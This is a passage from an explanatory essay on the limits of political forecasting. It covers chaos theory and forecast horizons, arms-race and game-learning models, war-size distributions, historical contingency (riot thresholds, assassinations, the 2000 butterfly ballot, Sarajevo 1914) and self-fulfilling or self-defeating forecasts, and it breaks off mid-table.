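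The index combines low wages, competition among elites and the weakness of the state. It leaves out factors that would help decide who wins, such as which faction is best organised and whose orders the army will follow. *Squeezed from the top* applies the theory to Chile's mass protests of 2019 and argues that it can identify dangerous periods, but that much still depends on what political actors do.

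The severity of a crisis is also hard to foresee. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos describe a study of 168 historical crises that found no typical crisis. A society that suffered one consequence of a crisis was not much more likely to suffer the others. Turchin and Korotayev's own list includes both the English Civil War, which ended with the king's execution, and the Chartist protests of the nineteenth century, which the British state survived without a revolution.

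## Is politics chaotic in the technical sense?

Structural theories can at best identify dangerous decades. One possible reason is that politics is chaotic in the mathematical sense, which is more precise than the everyday sense of "messy". No forecaster, however intelligent, can predict the detailed path of a chaotic system far ahead. Researchers have built several chaotic models of arms races and strategic rivalry, but nobody has shown that a real political system is chaotic.

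### What chaos is

A chaotic system follows fixed rules and stays within limits, but tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. *Chaos in War* (Tagarev, Dolgov and colleagues, 1994) contrasts chaos with randomness and with regular cycles. A chaotic system's future depends on its present state, whereas the next roll of a die doesn't depend on the last one. The system also never returns to exactly the same state, unlike a pendulum, which keeps returning to the same positions.

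Chaos is also different from complexity. A car factory has thousands of parts and is fairly predictable, while a single short equation can be chaotic. The ecologist Robert May studied this one, which describes an animal population from year to year:

next year's population = *r* × this year's population × (1 − this year's population)

The population is given as a fraction of its maximum, and *r* is the birth rate. If *r* is 2.5, the population settles at 60% of the maximum. If *r* is 3.2, it alternates between two levels. If *r* is 4, it changes chaotically. The table shows two populations with *r* = 4 that start almost equal.

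| Year | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 64.0% | 64.2% |
| 3 | 28.9% | 29.8% |
| 5 | 58.5% | 54.6% |
| 7 | 11.3% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 14.8% | 98.9% |

By year 10, the second population is more than six times as large as the first. The orderly cases and the chaotic one differ only in birth rate, so the same system can be predictable under some conditions and chaotic under others.

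### The horizon formula

The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical states move apart. A small initial error δ grows to about δe^(λ*t*) after time *t*. If Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, the forecast horizon is:

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose errors in estimating a government's support double every month, so λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per month. A 1% error then reaches 100% after ln(100) / 0.69 = 6.6 months. Measuring support a thousand times more precisely delays this by only ln(1,000) / 0.69 = 10 months, and measuring it a million times more precisely delays it by 20. Guinn's toy equation, in which each extra decimal place added about four seconds, follows the same rule.

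Heninger (2023) worked out a case in which physics sets the limit. A pinball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm and a distance *L* of 5 cm from the others. If the ball is slightly off its expected path, it hits the curved edge at a slightly different angle. A sideways error of *e* changes that angle by at least *e*/*R*, and the rebound doubles the change. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the sideways error is at least:

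2*Le*/*R* = (2 × 5 / 2)*e* = 5*e*

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has become 2.4 cm, which is larger than the disk's radius, so the ball may miss the disk. Quantum mechanics rules out a better starting measurement, because fixing the ball's position more precisely would make its speed less certain. Someone who knew the position to a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces. A measurement a million times more precise, to the size of an atom, would add fewer than nine bounces.

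Heninger could calculate this limit because the rules of the game are known exactly. But according to the review *Predictability*, the horizon formula is too naive for any realistic system, partly because errors grow faster at some times than at others, and partly because large errors may grow at a different rate from tiny ones. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* explains that large errors usually grow more slowly, so the true horizon can be longer than the formula gives.

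If small errors grow faster than large ones, precise measurement is also less useful, because the small errors it leaves grow quickly. *Predictability in the large* found that in turbulent fluids, the growth rate of an error of size δ is proportional to 1/δ², so halving an error makes it grow four times as fast. The forecast horizon, which is the time an error takes to grow from δ to the largest tolerable size Δ, is then proportional to Δ² − δ². A forecaster whose initial error is a tenth of the tolerable one already has 99% of the longest possible horizon, and better measurement could add only the last 1%. Nobody knows whether political errors grow like this, but if they did, better data would soon add almost nothing to the horizon.

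Scientists can also underestimate how far ahead a system can be predicted. Since Edward Lorenz's work in the 1960s, meteorologists have usually put the limit for detailed weather forecasts at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports that forecasts of past weather stayed useful for at least 33 days once their starting data had been adjusted. The adjustments relied on knowing how the weather had turned out, so nobody can make such forecasts in advance yet. The adjustments also helped less in a second weather model, which suggests that they partly corrected faults in the first. Still, if the limit for the atmosphere remains uncertain after half a century of research, any confident figure for politics is premature.

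### Arms races

Lewis Fry Richardson modelled an arms race with two equations in which each country's military spending responds to the other's. The physicist Alvin Saperstein made the responses nonlinear, so that doubling one side's spending need not double the other's reaction. In *Chaos and Determinism* (1986), he showed that such a model can shift from predictable to chaotic behaviour, and proposed that this shift represents the change from peace to war.

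Saperstein had already tested the idea using military spending from the years before the Second World War, with France, Britain and the Soviet Union on one side and Germany and Italy on the other. Faber and Koppelaar (1995), in *Chaos Theory and Social Science*, found the test almost worthless because each of its 12 equations rested on only two observations. Ten of the equations described stable spending. Only the Soviet response to Germany was chaotic, while the Soviet response to Italy alternated between two levels. Even if the estimates were reliable, most of these relationships would have appeared stable just before the war.

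Grossmann and Mayer-Kress refined the model in 1989. In their simulations, spending became chaotic more abruptly and under milder conditions than in a simpler version, but they did not test the model on real arms races. *Complex dynamics and control of arms race* (1997) presents a model in which complicated behaviour occurs only if neither country has an absolute advantage in its weapons and its ability to keep paying for them. If real rivalries worked the same way, lopsided ones would be easier to predict than evenly matched ones.

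None of these models shows that unpredictable spending causes war. Faber and Koppelaar point out that researchers had not settled whether arms races make war more likely. Saperstein later used chaos to think about unstable crises rather than to predict their outcomes, in *Chaos As A Tool For Exploring Questions of International Security* (1994).

### Rivals who learn from each other

Chaos can also arise when each side keeps adapting to the other. Richards reported experimental and real-world evidence that strategic decisions can be chaotic in *Is strategic decision making chaotic?* (1990). Tagarev and colleagues describe an experiment with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The experimenters judged the pattern of the players' choices over many rounds to be chaotic.

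The mathematical evidence is stronger. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer showed in 2002 that learning can be chaotic even in a version of rock-paper-scissors, as *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007) recounts. When one player's gain was always the other's loss, the players' strategies followed either a simple path or a chaotic one, depending on where they started.

To find out whether such games are unusual, Galla and Farmer generated games at random (*Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, 2011). Two simulated players, each with 50 possible moves, kept adjusting how often they used each move according to how well it would have done. The players usually settled into fixed strategies when they had short memories and directly opposed interests, but often never settled when they had long memories and unrelated interests. In the most complicated cases, a player would almost never use a move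 for a long time, then suddenly use it often.

This chaos would be easier to forecast where only a few quantities drive the system, because similar situations recur and an observer can check what happened after the earlier ones. If many quantities drive it, close matches are so rare that no realistic record contains enough of them. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are therefore impossible to learn from past play by any method. If they are right, a superintelligence studying an opponent's record would face the same limit as a person. But someone who also knew the players' aims and how they learn could work out the next few rounds.

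Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, found that the range of conditions in which players reliably reach a single stable outcome shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows. This may apply to politics, which has a great many players. When the players' interests overlapped, games outside that range usually had several possible stable outcomes rather than chaos. Countries that all want to avoid a nuclear war may be in a game of this kind. It may be easy to predict that their arrangement will last even if it is hard to predict which one they will reach.

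These models also assume that the payoffs never change and that everyone keeps learning by the same simple rule. Galla and Farmer think people's memories and responsiveness may put them in or near the chaotic range, although most of the supporting experiments used small games. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found chaos even when each player had only two moves. It leaves open whether such chaos occurs among real people, who would probably change how they learn as they play.

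### Why the data have not settled it

To measure a Lyapunov exponent from a historical record, researchers look for pairs of moments when the system was in nearly the same state and measure how fast the paths that followed moved apart. They need many such pairs, which become rarer as the system's dimension rises. The dimension is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe the system's long-run behaviour. *How to avoid potential pitfalls in recurrence plot based data analysis* (2010) gives a rule of thumb that the minimum is between 10^*D* and 30^*D* observations, where *D* is the dimension. A system of dimension 3 would need at least 1,000 to 27,000 observations, and one of dimension 5 would need at least 100,000 to 24 million.

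Tagarev and colleagues, officers at the US Air Command and Staff College, claimed to have found chaos in war using much shorter records. They estimated dimensions rather than Lyapunov exponents, and treated a low fractional value as a sign of chaos. Estimating a dimension takes less data, but still a lot. The last column of the table uses a rule from *Estimating fractal dimensions* (2021), which puts the minimum at about 10^(2 + 0.4*D*) data points for a dimension *D*.

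| Record | Observations | Estimated dimension | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence spending as a share of GNP, yearly | 53 | 1.2 | 300 |
| US aircraft losses in Vietnam, weekly | 443 | 2.9 | 1,400 |
| US soldiers killed in western Europe, 1944–45, daily | 196 | 3.2 | 1,900 |

All three records are too short by this standard, though long enough by a more lenient one. The results are also suspicious. For the 1944–45 campaign, the estimated dimension was 2.75 for all casualties but only 1.2 for casualties as a share of the army group's authorised strength. Such a simple adjustment should barely change a sound estimate. Tagarev and colleagues also relied on the ragged look of the graphs and their mixture of many frequencies, but random noise has both features.

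*Reconstruction, forecasting, and stability of chaotic dynamics from partial data* (2023) describes a machine-learning method that accurately estimated many of the Lyapunov exponents of a simulated system from about 100,000 observations, where older methods would have needed at least 10^14. At one observation a day, collecting 100,000 would take 274 years. Few governments have lasted that long, and none has kept the same voters, parties and weapons throughout. In May's equation, changing the birth rate halfway through the record would mix orderly years with chaotic ones, and a test that treated them as a single system could give a meaningless answer.

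Errors in the records also make chaos harder to detect. Faber and Koppelaar explain that if a simple deterministic rule generated the data and the measurements were perfect, plotting each value against the next would give points on a clean curve. Measurement errors scatter the points, and with enough scatter nobody can tell a chaotic process from a random one. Counts of battle deaths, for example, contain large errors.

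Even a model that fitted well might not help a planner. As Faber and Koppelaar point out, the same arms-race equation can describe a country that wants to dominate its rival and one that is merely afraid of it. Disarming might reassure the frightened country but tempt the ambitious one to attack, and the planner can't tell from the fitted equation which response to expect.

The available tests would probably miss chaos in politics, so their failure to detect it is not evidence that none exists. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) concludes that people show both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour at every scale, from molecules to societies. Some parts of politics may well be chaotic, while others, such as the date of a scheduled election, are not.

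### The sizes of wars

Wars can be hard to predict without being chaotic. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median war between states since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million, more than 2,000 times as many. The distribution of war sizes is heavy-tailed, which means that very large wars are rare but much more common than a bell curve would imply. Richardson studied this pattern in the mid-twentieth century.

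The estimates used by Clauset and colleagues imply that, among wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the share larger than any size *x* is proportional to *x*^−0.53. Wars above ten times a given size are therefore only about 3.4 times as rare (10^0.53) as wars above that size. A war that passes 7,000 deaths has roughly a 7% chance of eventually passing a million.

Clauset and colleagues trace the largest wars mainly to escalation. Very large wars were not unusually long and did not usually begin with intense fighting. In data from 1946 to 2008, each additional year of a conflict carried about a 10% risk that deaths would roughly double and a 1% risk that they would rise tenfold or more. The researchers simulated civil wars by drawing each war's length, first-year deaths and yearly changes from the historical record. The simulated wars closely matched real ones in size. Without the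 yearly changes, the simulation produced too few medium-sized wars.

In the same model's forecast of a hypothetical civil war in the United States, the most likely total was around 10,000 battle deaths, but most of the probability was spread between 1,000 and a million. A government deciding whether to risk such a war would learn little from the most likely figure.

The simulation multiplies deaths by random factors, so it produces heavy tails without chaos. It also leaves out who is fighting, why, and with what outside support, so it doesn't show that the uncertainty is irreducible. Clauset and colleagues hope that research into the causes of escalation will narrow the forecasts.

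### Predictable averages

Chaos limits forecasts of particular events much more than forecasts of averages. With *r* = 4, a tiny error in the starting population makes it impossible to predict the population in May's equation 50 years ahead. Over a long period, though, the population averages half its maximum and falls below a tenth of the maximum in about 20% of years. A forecaster who gives each distant year a 20% chance of such a low population will be well calibrated. Similarly, nobody can accurately forecast the temperature in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

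Political base rates work similarly. An insurer may be able to estimate fairly well how many governments will fall over the next ten years without knowing which ones. That is enough to set premiums across many countries, but a planner usually cares about a particular government in a particular crisis.

Averages also hold only while the underlying conditions last. Tagarev and colleagues suggest that the Earth's climate may have several regimes, such as ice ages and warmer periods, and that a small change could move it between them. Political conditions seem to shift too, since the Task Force's model of instability became less accurate when the causes of instability changed.

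Heavy tails make some averages unreliable even when conditions stay the same. If the pattern for wars between states continued without limit, the average death toll would never settle, because a war large enough to raise it again would eventually occur. The world's population limits how large a war can be, but a few huge wars still dominate the average. Forecasters can therefore estimate how many wars will start over several decades more reliably than how many people will die in them.

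### What the technical claim adds

Chaos could limit prediction even if political events followed fixed rules and a forecaster knew all of them, so intelligence alone might not let an adviser calculate the future. But the length of the horizon depends on λ, which nobody has reliably measured for any political system. If errors doubled every ten years instead of every month, a 1% error would take 66 years to reach 100%. Planetary orbits are chaotic, but errors in predicting them grow so slowly that astronomers can forecast eclipses centuries ahead.

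The case against long-range political forecasting doesn't depend on chaos. Random shocks would limit prediction even if the rest of politics didn't magnify small errors. The best evidence for a short horizon is still the record of actual forecasts, such as Tetlock's 25-year forecasts of border changes, where the advantage over the base rate shrank.

Chaos would matter most because it would determine how much forecasters gain from better information. Under the horizon formula, each tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast horizon by the same amount of time. In politics, though, learning one missing fact can often help more than measuring known quantities more precisely. In October 1973, a single well-placed source told Israel that war would begin the next day, which more precise counts of Egyptian tanks could not have revealed. Researchers could test for the chaotic pattern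 by giving forecasters increasingly precise information about the same situations and measuring how much further ahead they could predict.

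## How often do small accidents change political outcomes?

A political outcome can depend on a small accident even if politics isn't chaotic. For example, one vote can decide an otherwise tied election without any error growing exponentially. Historians call this contingency, meaning that the outcome depends on particular events that could easily have gone otherwise.

The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem places outcomes on a scale from necessary to contingent, where an outcome is more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions. Suppose one government has a majority of one seat and another has a majority of 80. A single lawmaker's illness on the day of a confidence vote could bring down the first but not the second, so the first government's survival is more contingent. A contingent outcome still has causes, and it need not involve chance. Even if strict physical laws determined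 whether the lawmaker fell ill, the government's survival would still depend on it.

An outcome that depends on a small accident can still be predictable. A party official who knows that the lawmaker is in hospital can foresee the defeat, while an outsider who knows only that the government is unpopular can't. Forecasters need more detail to predict such outcomes, but the uncertainty is irreducible only if nobody could have obtained that detail in time.

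### Why single stories mislead

Nobody can rerun 1914 or 1989 with one detail changed, so people tend to judge how much small accidents mattered from stories. Once they know how an event turned out, they often think it was bound to happen. A vivid account of how it nearly went the other way makes it seem less inevitable.

Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow studied both effects in experiments published in 2001. They asked experts to look back at episodes such as the Cuban missile crisis and judge how likely the actual outcome and its alternatives had been. Experts who thought through specific ways in which events could have gone differently judged the alternatives more likely. Some of their probabilities for the actual outcome and its alternatives then added up to more than 100%.

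Suppose a historian puts the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would have led to war at 10%. If asked separately about war starting from a clash at sea, a shot-down plane, a false alarm and an unauthorised launch, the same historian might give each 5%, or 20% in total, without having learned anything new. The longer list may have reminded the historian of real dangers, or it may just have made war easier to imagine. A collection of close calls and a feeling of inevitability are therefore both weak evidence about whether an outcome could have been different.

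### Threshold cascades

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) showed how a tiny difference between two crowds can produce a riot in one and not in the other. Each person has a threshold, the number of other people who must be rioting before they join. Someone with a threshold of 0 will riot alone, while people with high thresholds have more to lose, or less to gain, and wait until the crowd is big enough to make arrest unlikely.

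In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person joins a riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with the first person, because nobody else would join a single rioter. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching one troublemaker, although the crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

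In general, if *r* is the share of the crowd rioting at one moment, the share rioting at the next is:

next *r* = *F*(*r*)

Here *F*(*r*) is the share of people whose thresholds are no higher than *r*. The riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. The average threshold doesn't determine where it stops, as these examples from Granovetter show.

| Crowd of 100 | Number who riot |
|---|---|
| One person at each threshold from 0 to 99 | 100 |
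| The same, with the threshold of 1 changed to 2 | 1 |
| Bell curve, average 25, standard deviation just below 12.2 | About 6 |
| Bell curve, average 25, standard deviation just above 12.2 | Nearly 100 |

The makeup of a real crowd also depends on chance. Suppose a city's people are spread evenly over the thresholds from 0 to 99, and 100 of them gather at random. There is a 37% chance that nobody in the crowd has a threshold of 0, so nobody riots. There is a further 14% chance that the crowd contains exactly one such person and nobody with a threshold of 1, so that person riots alone. About half of these crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, although they come from the same city with the same grievances.

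Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that this fragility depends partly on Granovetter's unrealistic assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly, even if that means waiting forever for one more rioter. They let people occasionally join too early or hold back too long, with an average error rate of about 3%, and simulated random crowds of 100 at the critical standard deviation of 12.2. Without mistakes, almost everyone rioted in a quarter of the crowds, but the riot didn't spread that far in the rest. With mistakes, every crowd rioted, usually within 25 rounds, because someone eventually joined early and filled the gap.

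Individual randomness therefore made these crowds more predictable. The effect was stronger in crowds of 1,000 and much weaker in groups of ten, where fewer people could make a mistake that helped the riot spread. If the model is roughly right, it may be easier to predict whether a large, angry population will eventually protest than whether ten ministers will desert their prime minister. But randomness made other crowds less predictable. Under Granovetter's rules, crowds with too few instigators would certainly have stayed quiet, but some now rioted when someone started by accident. Macy and Evtushenko suggest this might explain surprises such as the Arab Spring.

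These are simulations, and neither paper measured anyone's threshold. The simulated crowds also have plenty of time for the helpful mistake to occur, but police may clear a real square first.

### Hidden preferences

Riots are hard to predict even when everyone's thresholds are known, and in a dictatorship people also have good reason to hide theirs. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) describes how people who dislike their government pretend to support it as long as the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. For example, an office worker may attend every official rally because they could lose their job for staying away.

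When people pretend to support a government, they make it look stronger to everyone else, so its opponents may not realise that they are in the majority. Then a minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger. A few people decide that it is safe to speak, which makes the opposition larger still, and support for a government that seemed secure can collapse. Kuran later applied the theory to the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe, which surprised both the participants and the governments they overthrew.

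The theory also explains why revolutions look inevitable afterwards. Once the government has fallen, people can safely say how much they hated it, and historians find grievances everywhere. Those grievances were real, but similar ones may exist in countries that have had no revolution. Some people may also exaggerate their earlier opposition once the new side is in power.

Some of this uncertainty can be reduced. Anonymous surveys can reveal some hidden discontent, and a government that could read everyone's private messages, as Amodei fears AI will allow, would learn much more. Thresholds are harder to discover than opinions, since people may not know what they would do in a crowd of 10,000 until they are standing in one. Errors in measuring thresholds matter more the closer a country is to the critical point. In Granovetter's bell-curve example, a forecaster who measured the standard deviation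 of thresholds as 8 or 16, give or take 2, could predict the outcome with some confidence. A measurement of 12 with the same margin of error would be nearly useless, because the true value could be on either side of the critical point.

### Assassination attempts

Whether an assassin's bullet or bomb kills a leader often depends on luck. In November 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking. To measure the effect of this kind of accident, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared countries where the leader died in an assassination attempt with countries where the leader survived one. They counted 251 serious attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004, 59 of which killed the leader.

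The comparison works because the two groups of countries were similar before the attempts. Comparing countries with and without assassinations would be misleading because leaders are more likely to face assassination attempts when their countries are already in trouble.

A country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. The assassination of a democratic leader had no clear effect on the type of government. This fits the idea that institutions limit the effects of accidents, since a democracy usually has an accepted way of replacing a dead leader, while an autocracy may depend on one person. Assassinations also seemed to intensify small conflicts and perhaps to shorten large ones.

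Thirteen points is a large effect for something decided by inches or minutes, but it also means that most of the autocrats' deaths made no difference to whether the country became democratic. The study compared successful attempts with failed ones, so some of the effect could come from crackdowns after the failures. It also measured only average effects on broad outcomes. If one leader's death led to a more aggressive foreign policy and another's to a milder one, the two could cancel out even though each death mattered a great deal.

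### The butterfly ballot

In the 2000 US presidential election, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by a certified margin of 537 votes out of almost six million. Palm Beach County used a "butterfly" ballot, which listed candidates on two facing pages with a single column of punch holes between them. The Democrat, Al Gore, was listed second on the left-hand page, but the second hole was for Pat Buchanan of the small Reform Party.

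Buchanan received 3,407 votes in Palm Beach County. *A statistical assessment of Buchanan's vote in Palm Beach County* (Smith, 2002) predicted his vote there from the other candidates' votes and the make-up of the population, and treated the actual number as surprisingly large. *The Butterfly Did It*, by Wand, Shotts and colleagues, concluded that more than 2,000 Democratic voters had chosen Buchanan by mistake. Absentee voters in the county used a different ballot, and Buchanan's share among election-day voters was about four times his share among absentees. No other Florida county had a significant gap between the two groups.

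If 2,000 of those votes had gone to Gore and nothing else had changed, he would have won Florida by 1,463. This is one of the clearest cases in political history of a small accident changing a major outcome. The county's elections supervisor had chosen the layout to make the print large enough for older voters.

Such cases are rare, though, because the election has to be extremely close. Suppose six million people vote in a race that the polls show as exactly tied, and the typical error in predicting the final margin is two percentage points, or 120,000 votes. An accident that costs one candidate 2,000 votes then changes the winner with a probability of about:

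0.4 × 2,000 / 120,000 = 0.7%

(The 0.4 is the height of a standard bell curve at its centre.) Elections contain many accidents, and a hundred independent ones of the same size, each equally likely to help either side, would partly cancel out. Together they would still change the winner about 5% of the time. Both figures would be much lower if the polls showed a safe lead instead of a tie. These numbers are illustrative, and a large accident such as a late scandal could change the winner far more often.

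### Parallel worlds

Granovetter's crowds are hypothetical, and Florida's election happened only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts came closer to rerunning history in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. In their experiment, known as Music Lab, 14,341 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads.

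Different songs became hits in different worlds. The researchers judged each song's quality by its popularity among people who couldn't see the counts. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. In a second version of the experiment, the website ranked the songs by popularity, which made the counts harder to ignore. The hits became bigger and harder to predict.

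Salganik and Watts later tried deceiving visitors about which songs were popular. In *Leading the Herd astray*, they report that most songs with falsely high or low counts became popular or unpopular to match, but that the very best songs recovered in the long run.

Macy and colleagues found similar effects with political opinions in a 2019 experiment that Macy and Evtushenko cite. Democrats and Republicans took positions on unfamiliar issues after seeing which party's supporters had agreed so far. The early answers largely determined which party ended up on which side, so the same position could become Democratic in one world and Republican in another. The experiment is weaker evidence about issues on which people already have firm views.

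Salganik and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the songs or the participants could not remove this unpredictability, but their experiment supports a slightly weaker conclusion. The eight groups were statistically alike, but they contained different people who arrived in a different order. A forecaster who knew each person's taste and when they arrived might have predicted the hits. No forecaster will know that much about an electorate, so the limit may still hold in practice.

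However, this limit applies to forecasts made before anyone has chosen. In the Music Lab worlds, a forecaster may have had a reasonable chance of picking the eventual winners after a fairly small number of downloads. Similarly, someone who watches a movement from its first days can do much better than someone who had to predict it a year earlier.

### Sarajevo, 1914

On 28 June 1914, several conspirators waited along the route of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, as he drove through Sarajevo. One threw a bomb, which missed him and injured people in another car. Later that morning the archduke's driver took a wrong turn, because nobody had told him the route had changed. He stopped to reverse near Gavrilo Princip, another conspirator, who shot the archduke and his wife. Within six weeks most of Europe's great powers were at war.

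Many people use this story to show that history depends on accidents. The opposing view is that Europe had many routes to the same war. The great powers had divided into rival alliances, their armies had plans that depended on moving first, and German leaders feared that Russia would soon be too strong to defeat. On this view, if Princip had missed, another crisis would have started the same war. Philosophers call an event overdetermined if it had more causes than it needed. Bakaiev's thesis, which discusses necessity as insensitivity, applies degrees of overdetermination to the First World War.

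Both sides can cite Europe's earlier crises, which show that dangerous crises were frequent but also that Europe could get through them. The powers had come close to war over Morocco in 1905 and 1911, over Bosnia in 1908 and during the Balkan Wars of 1912–13. If each crisis had a 20% chance of causing a general war, Europe had a 41% chance of avoiding one through four crises (0.8^4) but only an 11% chance through ten. The peaceful outcomes before 1914 would therefore be unsurprising whether war was very likely in the long run or the risk was much lower.

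Lebow (2009) recommends counterfactual thought experiments as a way to question assumptions, and also uses the First World War as a case. He has long argued that the war was highly contingent, and that the assassination of Franz Ferdinand did more than trigger a war that was waiting to happen. Franz Ferdinand had opposed war with Serbia, partly because he feared that it would bring in Russia. His death removed one of Vienna's strongest advocates of peace and gave supporters of war their best argument, and another crisis might not have done both.

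The many-routes view also holds only if the danger would have lasted. By 1917 Russia's rearmament might have made Germany more cautious or more desperate. A war that began then could have had different countries on each side, a different winner and different consequences for Russia and Germany.

The two views are partly about different outcomes. Many chains of events could have led to "a war between great powers before 1930", so that outcome may not have depended much on what happened in Sarajevo. "A war that begins in the summer of 1914, with Britain on the side of France and Russia" depended much more on particular events. Evidence about alliances and armaments supports the broad forecast far better than the narrow one. A general could have used the broad forecast to decide how many shells to stockpile, but a diplomat choosing what to say to Vienna in July needed to know whether war was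 coming that summer and which side Britain would take.

### When structure absorbs accidents

An accident has little lasting effect if other forces push the outcome back on course, as when a vice-president from the same party replaces a dead president. A single accident also matters less when there will be many more of the same kind. Granovetter considers a city where each gathering has a 10% chance of turning into a large riot. The chance of avoiding a riot is 90% with one gathering, 35% with ten, and about 0.5% with fifty. A forecaster can therefore be almost certain of a riot without knowing which gathering will start it. Turchin's distinction between pressures and triggers relies on the same logic.

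Elections offer less protection against small accidents because they happen on one day, the loser can't ask for another try, and a difference of a few hundred votes can put a different party in power for years. Decisions by a single ruler or a small group are also vulnerable, because there may be nobody to correct one person's mistake or replace one person's judgement.

Whether a better forecaster could have foreseen an accident depends mostly on how early its causes came together. In June 1914 a spy could have discovered the plot against Franz Ferdinand, and a careful official could have judged the visit dangerous. But nobody could have known that his driver would take a wrong turn until minutes before it happened. The plot itself didn't exist a year earlier. Greater intelligence would have helped a forecaster predict the danger of an attempt, but would hardly have helped predict its success.

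Palm Beach County, Florida, made its ballot public before the 2000 election, and a usability expert could have warned that some Gore supporters would punch the wrong hole. To predict that these mistakes would decide the presidency, the expert would also have had to predict the statewide margin to within about 2,000 votes, which no poll can do. But the polls did show that Florida was close, which was reason enough to check every county's ballot, even without knowing which one would matter.

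## What happens when a prediction changes what it predicts?

If a usability expert had warned Palm Beach County about its ballot and the county had redesigned it, the mistakes the expert predicted would not have happened. This is an example of reflexivity, in which a prediction, or an action based on it, changes the event it concerns. Voters, generals and governments respond to forecasts, whereas a comet's orbit doesn't depend on what astronomers publish. Reflexivity could therefore limit political forecasting even for someone who knew everything else about the situation.

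### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton told a story about a sound bank in 1932. A false rumour that it was insolvent made depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank failed because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In the same way, two countries that think war between them is inevitable can cause one by arming in response to each other.

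A forecast can also lead people to act in ways that make it wrong. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, cites the biblical prophet Jonah, who foretold the destruction of Nineveh and was surprised when its people repented and the city survived. In a standard modern example, an economist predicts a glut of wheat, so farmers plant something else and the glut doesn't happen.

The philosopher Karl Popper used the term "Oedipus effect" for the influence of a prediction on the predicted event. In the Greek myth, a prophecy that Oedipus will kill his father leads his parents to abandon him, so he doesn't recognise his father when he later kills him.

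In *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle* (2014), the investor George Soros, who studied under Popper, makes the stronger claim that people try to understand the world and to change it at the same time, and that each effort interferes with the other. Saying "I love you" may change how the other person behaves, and so whether the statement stays true, whereas "It is raining" is true or false whatever anyone believes. Soros concludes that the future of human affairs is genuinely uncertain. But he also says that understanding reflexivity helped him anticipate the 2008 financial crisis, so even he thinks that people can foresee some reflexive events.

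It is hard to show that a belief caused its own fulfilment, because people also form beliefs by noticing what is already true. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposes asking whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. By that test, the kind of bank failure in Merton's story was probably rare. Runs did force some sound American banks to suspend withdrawals, but Biggs finds little evidence that they often made solvent banks fail. In the Chicago panic of 1932, the banks that failed were already weaker than those that survived. Similarly, pundits who predict a government's fall shortly before it happens may just have noticed that the government was weak.

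### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing them could make them false (recounted in Perdomo 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved this conclusion too strong by showing that a forecaster can allow for the public's reaction and publish a number that is correct once people have reacted to it. Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point. Also in 1954, Herbert Simon applied the same reasoning to elections.

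Suppose a forecaster publishes a candidate's expected share of the vote, and the actual share depends on that forecast. A forecast of 0% can't be too high, and a forecast of 100% can't be too low. If the actual share changes without sudden jumps as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, at least one forecast must match the actual share that results from it.

For example, suppose some voters like to back a winner. If the published forecast is *f*, the candidate's share of the vote is:

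*v* = 0.3 + 0.5*f*

A forecast of 60% is correct, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. In another election, voters prefer to help whoever is behind:

*v* = 1.2 − 1.4*f*

Here the correct forecast is 50%, because 1.2 − 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. (Shares stop at 0% and 100%.)

A forecaster who knows the equation can solve it directly. Otherwise, they might publish a forecast, ask voters how they now plan to vote, publish the result as the new forecast, and repeat. The table shows what happens if the first forecast is 52%.

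| Forecast | Voters back the leader | Voters back the underdog |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| 2nd | 56.0% | 47.2% |
| 3rd | 58.0% | 53.9% |
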